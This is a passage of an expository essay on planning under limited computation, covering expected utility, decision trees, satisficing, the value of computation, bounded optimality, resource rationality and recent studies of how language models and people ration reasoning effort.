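# Planning over time with limited computation, compared with unbounded optimisation

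## Perfect optimisation and the limits of real agents

Planning means deciding now what to do later. Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) should choose when it cannot be sure what will happen. It usually describes planning as an agent without limits would do it. Such an agent, called an unbounded optimiser, always takes the action with the highest expected utility and needs no time or effort to find it.

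Real agents have limited time and memory. A person may have an hour for a problem that deserves a year, and she forgets half of what she worked out yesterday. People cope by making partial plans, which settle some of what they will do and leave the rest open. They also aim at sub-goals, which are intermediate states on the way to a further goal, and do a great deal from habit, without working out the consequences again. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to judge this behaviour, and they nearly always measure it against the unbounded optimiser.

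### Expected utility and the decision tree

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To get the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p_a(s)\,u(s)$$

In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) gives the example of an action that leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9. The action's expected utility is 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8.

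The usual defence of maximising expected utility, rather than some other quantity, starts from consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out three conditions on preferences between gambles. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. Second, if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

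The "as if" matters because the theory's conditions describe good choices without specifying how to find them. Doyle points out that a rational agent need not calculate anything, as long as it ends up with an option that is in fact the best by its own preferences. For example, a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes may choose perfectly without any calculation.

The standard model of choices spread over time is a decision tree. It branches where the agent chooses and where chance intervenes, and each path ends in an outcome with a utility. For example, a courier has to get a parcel across a river. She can take the ring road, which is slow but reliable and worth 7. Or she can take the river road, see whether the bridge is clear (probability 0.6) or jammed (0.4), and then choose between the bridge and a tunnel. The bridge is worth 10 if clear and 0 if jammed.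 The tunnel is worth 4 either way.

Backward induction solves the tree from its far end. If the bridge is clear, she should cross it, which is worth 10. If it is jammed, she should take the tunnel, which is worth 4. The river road is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. This is more than 7, so she should set off along the river.

She could also have compared complete strategies. A complete strategy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation that might arise (reinforcement learning calls this a policy). Here there are five:

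| Complete strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Ring road | 7 |
| River road, then the bridge whatever she sees | 6 |
| River road, then the tunnel whatever she sees | 4 |
| River road, then the bridge if clear and the tunnel if jammed | 7.6 |
| River road, then the tunnel if clear and the bridge if jammed | 2.4 |

The two methods agree. The table also shows why she has to think about the second choice before making the first. If she assumed she would stay on course for the bridge, she would value the river road at 6 and wrongly take the ring road.

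### A whole life as one decision

The table treats two choices as one, an approach the statistician Leonard Savage generalised in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He imagines a man finishing an omelet, with five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, beside it. The man can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A critic might object that a spoiled omelet would leave him with another decision, what to have for breakfast. Savage replied that the list of acts was too short. "Break into bowl" should be divided into several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if it is rotten. With a long enough list of acts, a series of decisions becomes a single choice of strategy at the start.

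In the idealisation behind Savage's book, a person "has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live it. The person compares every complete strategy for the rest of life, considering every way the world might be, and chooses one. Savage adds in a footnote that the idea applies to a baby only from the time, if ever, that the child becomes mature enough to make such a choice.

Savage thought no one could choose a plan for their whole life in advance. He contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap" with the one about crossing bridges when you come to them, and called the first "utterly ridiculous" when taken to its logical extreme. His objection was that the task is beyond human powers, not that people might later regret their choice. He added that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on this principle is impossible.

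According to Savage, people instead isolate a small world, a problem simple enough for them to compare all their options before acting. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Jones treats these as three certain outcomes, but the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm.

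Savage also proved that a simplified small world can satisfy all his consistency postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. For example, suppose that the holiday has a probability of one half, and that the convertible is worth 3 more than nothing to Jones if he gets the holiday and 1 more if he does not, so 2 on average. A ticket that pays out the convertible only if the holiday happens is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or three quarters of the convertible's average value. An observer who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.75. The distortion disappears only if the differences in value between the prizes do not depend on the events in question.

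In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that later economists dropped Savage's restriction and now apply the theory everywhere. He thinks the task is even harder than the proverb about bridges suggests, since a person would have to work through the implications of every piece of information she might ever receive.

### How the work grows

It is easy to underestimate that job by counting the wrong thing. Suppose an agent acts five times, with two actions open to it each time, and makes one of two possible observations after each action. There are 2⁵ = 32 sequences of actions, which anyone could write on a napkin. But a sequence takes no account of what the agent learns on the way. A complete strategy names a first action, then an action for each of the two possible observations, then one for each of the four possible pairs, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 +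 16 = 31 points at which it has to name an action, and so 2³¹ strategies, about 2.1 billion. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the general formula. With A actions, O observations and T steps, the number of strategies is

$$A^{(O^T-1)/(O-1)}$$

The count grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Going from five steps to six raises it from 2³¹ to 2⁶³, or roughly nine billion billion.

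A defender of the ideal can fairly reply that backward induction avoids listing strategies, because it visits each decision point in the tree only once. The tree has more than 31 decision points, since different past actions lead to different branches. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) separates histories by actions as well as observations, and counting this way gives 341 decision points in the five-step case. Backward induction therefore needs 341 comparisons instead of two billion. But the number of decision points grows quickly with the number of steps, and at twenty steps the same kind of tree has about 367 billion.

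A planner can merge different histories that lead to the same situation, but this gets harder when the agent cannot see the state of the world and has to infer it from partial evidence. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes exact backward induction for such problems. With A actions and O observations, each step back turns n candidate valuations into as many as A × n^O. With two actions and two observations, a single valuation can grow to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then 2³¹ candidates. Many of these may never be the best for any belief about the state, and a program can discard them. But the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for PSPACE-complete problems, and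 most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Even an agent that was given the best strategy would need enough memory to store it. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes, each history of observations may call for a different action, so with ten possible observations at each of ten steps, a single strategy can have more than 11 billion entries. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) addresses the possibility that the optimal strategy may not fit in memory by looking instead for the best one that a machine of fixed size can store.

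Chess is a well-defined problem, but perfect play has not been computed for the whole game. The published tables of perfect play cover positions with at most seven pieces, according to *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026). The game starts with 32. Players and chess programs therefore cut the game tree off at some depth, estimate the value of the position at each cut, and use backward induction on the remaining tree.

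### Ten deliveries and two kinds of limit

The courier's ordinary working day raises the same difficulty. She can deliver ten parcels to ten addresses in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Checking one order per second without a break would take her 42 days, though her phone could check them all in moments (for twenty parcels, checking a billion orders per second would take 77 years). The main difficulty is that traffic changes during the day, and a fixed order can't respond to it. If she learns after each delivery whether the main road is clear or blocked, and can choose her next stop accordingly, the number of complete strategies for ten parcels has 225 digits.

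Traffic also changes while she thinks. Each minute she spends at the kerb comparing routes makes her traffic report a minute older and all ten deliveries a minute later. The tree has no branch for time spent planning, because the unbounded optimiser plans instantly.

Two different things could keep her from finding the best route. The first is that she does not know whether the bridge will be jammed at nine. Expected utility already handles this limit of information, because she can give the jam a probability and carry on as she did with one parcel. An unbounded optimiser could know just as little about the bridge.

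Now suppose she knew every travel time for the whole day. The best order would follow from what she knew, but she still would not know it. This is a limit of computation, and probability does not help because the standard theory assumes that a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. In a 1967 remark reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the bettor must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and said he was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox but could not demonstrate it.

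Memory and attention belong on this second side. The courier cannot remember all the alternatives, whose number has 225 digits, or even one full strategy. News can also arrive faster than she can take it in, so that she drives into the closure even though she has heard about it on the radio. Doyle describes reasoners who act on old beliefs because changing a belief takes time and effort, so their actions do not reflect all the information they have.

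The two kinds of limit overlap somewhat. Probability can represent doubt about which of the listed possibilities is true, but Doyle notes that the theory also assumes a complete list of options and a complete set of preferences. Hammond's example is the sailors in Homer who passed the Sirens. Their decision tree had two branches, a short route near the island and a long way round, and they chose correctly given that tree. The tree left out death on the island entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability.

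The courier will probably decide to do the north bank first and the south bank after lunch, leaving the order within each half open. She will probably also aim to be over the river by nine, and start with the street behind the depot because she always does. Compared with choosing from the full list of strategies, each of these decisions looks like a lapse, because it rules out options she has never examined, one of which may have been the best.

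Many psychologists would have scored it that way. Gigerenzer's *The rationality wars* (2024) recounts how the heuristics-and-biases programme of the 1970s, which studied errors of judgment, treated expected utility as a universal norm and departures from it as biases, although Savage himself had dismissed that view. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon had already proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rationality suited to the information and computing power that creatures actually have. He suggested satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough. Others have since proposed bounded optimality, a standard for the program that an agent runs rather than for each act, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of planning on intentions, which are states of being settled on an action. Hammond would keep more of the old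 ideal by letting the agent simplify the problem but still requiring the best answer to the simplified version. Despite their disagreements, these writers all have to decide whether the courier's plan, sub-goal and habit are defects in an optimiser or good reasoning for someone who has ten parcels in the van and no time to consider everything.

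## Standards of rationality for agents with limited computation

In expected utility theory, rationality is a property of actions. A courier's choice of road is rational if it is the best one given what she knows. But she also decides how long to look at the map before setting off, and over the years she has developed a routine for planning her mornings. Her planning time and her routine can both be sensible even on a day when she doesn't take the best road. The standards that economists, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed for agents with limited computation differ mainly in whether they apply to the action, the planning time or the routine.

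### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Simon's satisficing still applies to the action, but requires only that it be good enough. The agent's aspiration level is the lowest value she will accept. If the courier will accept any parking space within a hundred metres of the door, she takes the first one she finds, and her choice is not a mistake even if there is a closer space round the corner.

Everything then depends on the aspiration level. If it is too low, she carries parcels half the length of the street, and if it is too high, she circles the block all morning. In simple cases one can calculate the best level. Suppose that options turn up one at a time, that their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each look costs *c*. An agent who already has an option worth *a* gains (1 − *a*)²/2 on average from one more look, because the next option beats *a* with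 probability 1 − *a*, and by (1 − *a*)/2 on average when it does. She should stop once this gain is no more than *c*, so the best aspiration level is

$$a^* = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

If each look subtracts 0.02 from the value she ends up with, the level is 0.8. One option in five reaches it, so she looks at five on average and loses 0.1. The option she takes is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves her with an average of 0.8, compared with 0.48 if she takes the first option she sees.

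The calculation requires the spread of values and the cost of looking, and she may know neither. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian accepted that satisficing describes how some real decision-makers behave, but complained that nobody had turned it into general advice. Researchers had worked out the best aspiration level for certain problems, but only for agents whose design was otherwise fixed.

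In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent chooses a course of thinking together with the action it leads to. For example, a type II chess player with three minutes for a move examines the lines of play that lead her to the best move she can find in that time. She is still rational if she misses a better move that would have taken an hour to find.

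Deliberation can have drawbacks besides the time it takes. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), which first appeared in the 1980s, splits the value of a medical expert system into two parts. One is the benefit of knowing more about the case, such as the likely outcomes and the treatments available. The other is the drawbacks of using the program, which include the delay and the doctor's difficulty in following the reasoning behind its recommendation. For a doctor who counts both parts, a crude rule that answers at once can be worth more than a full analysis, even if she fully accepts expected utility theory.

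### The value of one more computation

To apply Good's definition, an agent needs to know what a piece of thinking is worth before doing it. Suppose the courier has a route A worth 10. She has also written down the travel times for a route B through the back streets, but has not added them up. She thinks B is worth 12 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7.

Without doing the sum, she expects B to be worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8, so she takes A and gets 10. If she does the sum, she has a 0.3 chance of finding that B is worth 12 and switching to it. Otherwise she stays with A. Her expected result is then 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6. Doing the sum therefore raises her expected result by 0.6, so she should do it only if she loses less than that by spending the time on it.

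The general formula goes back to work by Russell and Eric Wefald around 1990. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c*, for an agent with beliefs *b*, as

$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

where *b′* stands for the beliefs she might have afterwards. The first term in the brackets is what she expects from her best option after the computation, and the second is what she expects from her best option now. It follows that a computation is worth nothing if it cannot change her choice. If B could only be worth 9 or 6, she would still be unsure about it, but adding up the times would be a waste of effort because she would take A in either case.

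The formula treats the result of a calculation as an uncertain event, like the weather. This gives a partial answer to Savage's puzzle about the bettor who must name a remote digit of π. She can give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. If a correct answer pays 1, a guess is worth 0.1, so computing the digit adds up to 0.9. But the standard theory rules out uncertainty about the result of a calculation, so an agent who reasons about the value of her own computations has to depart from it. The usual defence of this departure is that no real agent could comply with the theory.

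### Computations as actions

Most thinking takes more than one step, and what the agent learns from one step affects which step she should take next, so thinking is also a planning problem. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

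In a metalevel Markov decision process the actions are computations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, define the state as the list of results that the agent has obtained so far. Every computation costs *c* and adds a result to the list, with a probability that depends on the earlier results. There is also one special action, which is to stop thinking. When the agent stops, she takes the option that looks best and receives its expected utility. The value of a complete strategy π for this process is

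$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of computations she performs before stopping and μᵢ(S_N) is the expected utility of option *i* given everything she has worked out by then. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats complete strategies of this kind as mathematical descriptions of how a person might decide. Satisficing is one of them: work out the value of the next option, stop if it reaches the aspiration level, and otherwise go on to another.

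The shortcut of evaluating each computation as if it were the last can make an agent stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B's value is the sum of the values of two stretches of road, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Working out one stretch cannot change the courier's choice of A, because even if it is worth 6, she will expect only 6 + 3 = 9 from B. Neither computation has any value on its own, so the shortcut makes her stop at once. But if both stretches are worth 6, B is worth 12. She can work out one stretch and go on to the other only if the first is worth 6. This gives her a one in four chance of gaining 2, an expected gain of 0.5, and takes one and a half computations on average. It is better than stopping at once as long as each computation uses up less than a third of a unit of value.

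Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the shortcut recommends another computation, the best strategy also continues, so the shortcut errs only by stopping too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this error by defining the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. This definition is better, but to apply it the agent has to consider the computations it might perform later.

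Only a limited amount of thinking can be worthwhile. Hay and colleagues showed that the expected number of computations under the best strategy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the back-streets example, perfect information about B was worth 0.6. If the courier could approach the answer only in small steps that each subtracted 0.05, the best strategy would take at most 12 steps on average.

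A perfectly rational agent can sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as she likes. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure leaves her exactly as unsure as before. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again now, because she can't recover the computation she has already used. Such ties can keep recurring, so she may run many simulations before she decides.

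### The regress

The agent still has to find the best strategy for her metalevel process, and this takes thought. If she tries to decide how much thought to give it, she has a third problem, and so on without end. This regress could plausibly be the paradox that Savage suspected but could not demonstrate.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, worked out how much harder the problem becomes when an agent must also decide how long to plan. Lin's agent runs a planning program that can recommend an action at any time and usually improves its recommendations the longer it runs. At each moment the agent either follows the current recommendation or lets the program run a little longer while the world carries on. In one example, a Mars rover gets a better plan by thinking longer, but a sandstorm is approaching. Lin proved that finding the best division of time between thinking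 and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program. The extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work, so deciding how long to plan does not add another exponential increase.

The proof is constructive. One runs the planning program to the end and records every stage. One then builds a larger decision problem, in which each state pairs a situation in the world with a stage of the program, and solves it by standard methods.

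Lin nevertheless calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", because even a polynomial increase in difficulty can be large. If planning takes a million steps and metareasoning takes the square of that, the agent needs a trillion steps to decide how many of the million planning steps to take. She would also have to divide her time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress again. The method used in the proof runs the planning program to the end, so the agent does all the planning she hoped to cut short. Finally, she has to know in advance how the program's recommendations will change as it runs. A real agent would have to learn this from experience, which makes the problem harder still.

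Lin's practical method returns to the shortcut of assuming, at every moment, that the next bit of thinking will be the last. The agent estimates the value of that thinking from upper and lower bounds that the planning program keeps on the cost of reaching the goal. In simulations, this worked best where there was much to gain from timing the thinking well. The regress stops because the agent uses the shortcut without first working out whether it should.

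If type II rationality requires the best possible deliberation for each decision, an agent who follows a rough stopping rule falls short of it, and the theorist has to explain why such a rule is allowed. Good himself proposed a fairly simple stopping rule for chess. Russell and Subramanian found it hard to see how a type II agent could justify such a rough rule, as long as the theory applies to one decision at a time.

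### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian applied the standard of rationality to the agent's program. They distinguished four standards. The perfectly rational agent is the unbounded optimiser. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think. A chess program that searches the whole game tree is calculatively rational, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality is their version of Good's type II rationality. A boundedly optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

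Let *M* be a machine, *L_M* the set of programs that can run on it and **E** the range of environments it may face, each with a probability. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The formula has no separate penalty for computation time. If a program is slow, the chess clock runs out while it computes, which lowers *V*. The set *L_M* is finite and contains only programs that *M* can run, so at least one of them must be best, and the standard never requires the impossible. Perfect rationality often does, because there may be no program in *L_M* that behaves like the unbounded optimiser. The best program is still not easy to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number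 with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were "not yet ready to announce" which of them plays the best tournament chess.

They found the best program for a simple mail sorter. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to scan the address on each one and send it to a bin before the next arrives. It has a set of neural networks that can read the address, and the slower ones are more accurate. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine acts on the most accurate reading it has completed, or rejects the current letter if it has none.

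A small example shows why the order of the networks matters. Suppose one network takes 1 second and is right half the time, another takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The quick network finishes in time with probability 0.9, so alone it sorts 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of letters correctly. The slow network finishes in time with probability 0.5, so alone it also sorts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% correctly. If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, it uses the quick network's reading when the next letter arrives between seconds 1 and 6, and the slow network's reading when it arrives later. This sorts 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 61% correctly. If the arrival time were known, running the quick network first would gain nothing, and the best program would run only the most accurate network that finishes in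 time.

Russell and Subramanian simulated the sorter with 40 networks. At the best working speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived more irregularly.

Finding the single best program is rarely feasible for anything more complicated than this, and a slightly different machine may have a different best program. They therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l′* and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

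$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster, *n* measures how complex the environment is, and *V\** is the program's utility in the worst environment of that complexity. So in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well as any rival if it gets a machine that is a constant factor faster. No fixed factor of extra speed will rescue a program that fails this test. (The standard is worth little if *k* is enormous, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledged.)

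Under the looser standard, a designer can handle an unknown deadline by running in sequence programs built for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If the true deadline is 5 seconds, the program built for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best one built for 5. Running the series through that program takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast, which meets the deadline. The same arithmetic works for any deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing it.

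Bounded optimality also suggests that the regress can be avoided if someone or something other than the agent does the optimising. An engineer works out the order of the networks before the sorter handles its first letter, and the effort is worthwhile because the machine will sort millions of letters. The machine then runs the networks in that order without calculating how long to deliberate. Learning can take the engineer's place. Russell and Subramanian showed that if each learned network comes within ε of the best network with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within δ of the truth, the resulting program very probably falls short of the best by no more than ε + 2δ. Evolution could have optimised the human brain in a similar way.

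This reply answers the charge that the standard is incoherent, since an agent can be bounded-optimal without knowing it or having worked anything out. The reply gives less reason to think that real agents are close to bounded-optimal. The engineer also has limited time, and has to search through programs, which are far more numerous than actions. Evolution and learning fit a program to past environments, and the next one may be different. The best program for a whole working life will give the wrong answer on some mornings. If the courier notices such a morning, she has to decide whether to depart from her routine, which is the problem of when to reopen a plan.

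### Resource rationality and the choice of limits

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version resource rationality. In Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, the thing to be chosen is a heuristic, meaning a way of reaching a decision. For a brain *B* that can carry out the heuristics *H_B*, in an environment *E* and a starting situation *s*₀, the resource-rational heuristic is

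$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho) \mid h, s_0, B, E]$$

The cost depends on the time *t_h* the heuristic takes and on the mental resources ρ it occupies, which the person could have used for something else. Lieder uses the formula both as a standard for how people should think and as a starting point for explaining how they actually think.

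Accounting for the computational resources that methods use can reverse their ranking. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Every scrambled cube has a solution of at most 20 moves, but these solutions come from a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. That is a good result for somebody who has to memorise the method, even though it is poor when judged only by the number of moves.

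Satisficing can also result from optimisation. Lieder describes a choice between several bets, each of which pays a different amount depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Looking at a payoff costs the equivalent of 1 cent, no payoff exceeds 25 cents, and one colour is much more likely than the rest. A program that searched for the best strategy produced one that looks only at what each bet pays on the most likely colour and takes the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. The aspiration level, which Simon had to assume, here follows from the payoffs and the cost of looking.

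The standards can disagree about the same behaviour, such as the courier's habit of starting with the street behind the depot.

| Standard | Object of choice | When her habit meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | An action | The street is an acceptable place to start |
| Perfect rationality | An action | No other first stop has a higher expected utility |
| Calculative rationality | An action, however late | It matches what a full calculation would have recommended when she began |
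| Type II or metalevel rationality | A course of thinking and the action it leads to | No further thought this morning would have repaid its cost |
| Bounded optimality | A program | It is part of the best program her brain can run, over all the days she may face |
| Resource rationality | A heuristic | No other heuristic open to her does better in this situation, after costs |

The last two rows depend on what her brain can do and how much time and effort thinking takes her, and nobody can observe these directly. A sceptic may therefore suspect that researchers choose the limits to fit the behaviour. Lieder's procedure gives some grounds for this. The researcher describes the problem the mind is solving, assumes a class of methods and the time and effort each requires, derives the best method and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher may revise the description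 of the problem or the assumed limits and try again.

Suppose, for example, that a person's first guess is 16 units from the truth, that each adjustment halves the error, and that she loses a point per unit of error. Successive adjustments gain her 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If she stops after two, a researcher can call this optimal by assuming that the effort of each adjustment is as bad for her as losing 3 points. If she stops after three, the researcher can assume 1.5 points instead. A researcher who is free to choose this number can make almost any stopping point look rational.

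But the researcher must then use the same number when conditions change. If the penalty for error doubles, the successive gains become 16, 8, 4 and 2, and someone who loses 3 points for each adjustment should now make exactly three. If she still makes two, the explanation has failed. Lieder reports predictions of how a bias should change as time becomes more valuable or errors are penalised more heavily, and found support for them in experiments on people. He also estimates that people choosing between risky bets are, on average, at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be, so the method can show that people fall short of its standard. The charge is therefore fair when a researcher infers the number from one pattern of behaviour and uses it only to explain that pattern, but it has less force when the same number predicts something new. It hardly arises for machines like the mail sorter,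 because the engineer knows how fast the hardware is.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token in the chain, which is a word or piece of a word, takes time and costs money to generate. Researchers can count the tokens and check the answers, so these models are a good way to test the value of computation.

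Many models let the user choose how much they reason, with settings such as low, medium or high. *GIM* (2026) measured the gain from each increase and found that moving from low to medium raised scores on the benchmark's ability scale by an average of 0.42 for spatial and intuitive problems, but by only 0.17 for problems about satisfying constraints. Using one setting for every question will therefore use too many tokens on some questions and too few on others.

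De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to make the adjustment themselves. They scored each chain of reasoning *z* for a question *x* with correct answer *y* by

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \cdot \text{length}(z)$$

where π is the model's own probability for the answer and γ is the price of a token. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 earns log 4, or about 1.4, before the charge for its length. For each question they sampled four chains, kept those that scored above the average, trained the model on them and repeated the process. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains leading to the correct answer without charging for length. With two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, their method used 23% and 32% fewer tokens. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1% and from 61.9% to 63.5%, though the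 margins of error overlap. The models also shortened their reasoning most on the easier questions.

Training accounts for the value of computation in advance, much as the engineer did for the mail sorter, so the trained model does not calculate it when it answers. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, took a similar approach with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that begins each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 78.2%.

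Whether Kassenaar and colleagues' saving in computation justifies the loss of accuracy depends on the weight given to each token. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) proposes a score that subtracts a penalty for computation from accuracy. At its middle setting, a gain of 1% in accuracy justifies at most 2% more computation, so the saving is easily worth the loss. If computation has no weight, the result is slightly worse than before. Here the designer sets the weight explicitly, whereas a psychologist has to infer it.

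Judging whether to continue is harder in the middle of a problem. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, directly measured the value of continuing. They stopped two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at regular points in their reasoning, took an answer, and compared it with the answer each model gave after another 256 tokens. The extra reasoning corrected 26.6% of wrong answers for one model and 18.9% for the other, but made 1.4% and 1.9% of correct answers wrong. If these averages held for every question, and token use didn't matter, it would be worth continuing whenever the chance of being wrong was above about 5% for the first model and 9% for the second.

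The averages do not hold for every question, because some wrong answers are much easier to correct than others. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is therefore not enough to predict whether more reasoning will help. Chu and colleagues tested simple controllers that tried to predict this from easily computed signals, such as how long the model had kept the same answer. The controllers did little better than a rule that estimated only whether the current answer was wrong. They also looked just one step ahead, so they may have stopped too early, a problem Hay and colleagues described.

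Models do worse when several problems share one budget, a situation closer to the courier's. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with each question's point value shown and a single limit on total reasoning tokens. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48. The correlation between point value and tokens was 0.11 in those exams and zero in the 5-question exams. On average, the five smaller models did substantial work on only about 8 of the 20 questions, and a preview version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on fewer than 5.

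Fan and colleagues tested only DeepSeek and Qwen models, and larger proprietary systems may do better. When told that the questions differed in difficulty and cost, and that they should plan how to use the budget, the tested models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the questions worth more.

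## How people ration planning and attention

A person's steps of thought leave no record, unlike a language model's chain of reasoning, and the final choice reveals little about those steps. In one puzzle with only eight possible routes, a person could examine the stops in more than 2.7 billion sequences before choosing a route. To test whether people allocate thought in a resource-rational way, psychologists have looked for ways to make planning visible. Some charge people for each look ahead, and others measure how long people hesitate or what they remember afterwards.

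### Looking ahead at a price

The eight-route puzzle comes from Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), who had players look ahead by clicking a mouse. The player moves a spider three steps outward from the centre of a web. Four arms leave the centre, and each forks at its last step. Every stop is worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Clicking on a stop reveals its value, but the player then has to wait three seconds. In the basic version she can click only on stops next to the centre or next to one she has already revealed, so she explores each route in the order she would travel it.

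An unseen stop is worth 0 on average. If the player clicks on one stop next to the centre and then chooses a route, she gains 10 a quarter of the time and 5 a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes another arm, so the click is worth 3.75 points. Once she has found a 10, no single further click can improve her choice. The first stop on another arm can at best equal the 10, and a −10 further along her own arm would only bring it level with the others. The one-step shortcut would therefore make her stop clicking, as it did with the courier's two stretches of road. But with two more clicks, one on the second stop and one on an end of the fork, she could pick the better-looking end and gain another 3.75 points on average. If three seconds of waiting are as bad as losing one point, she should keep clicking.

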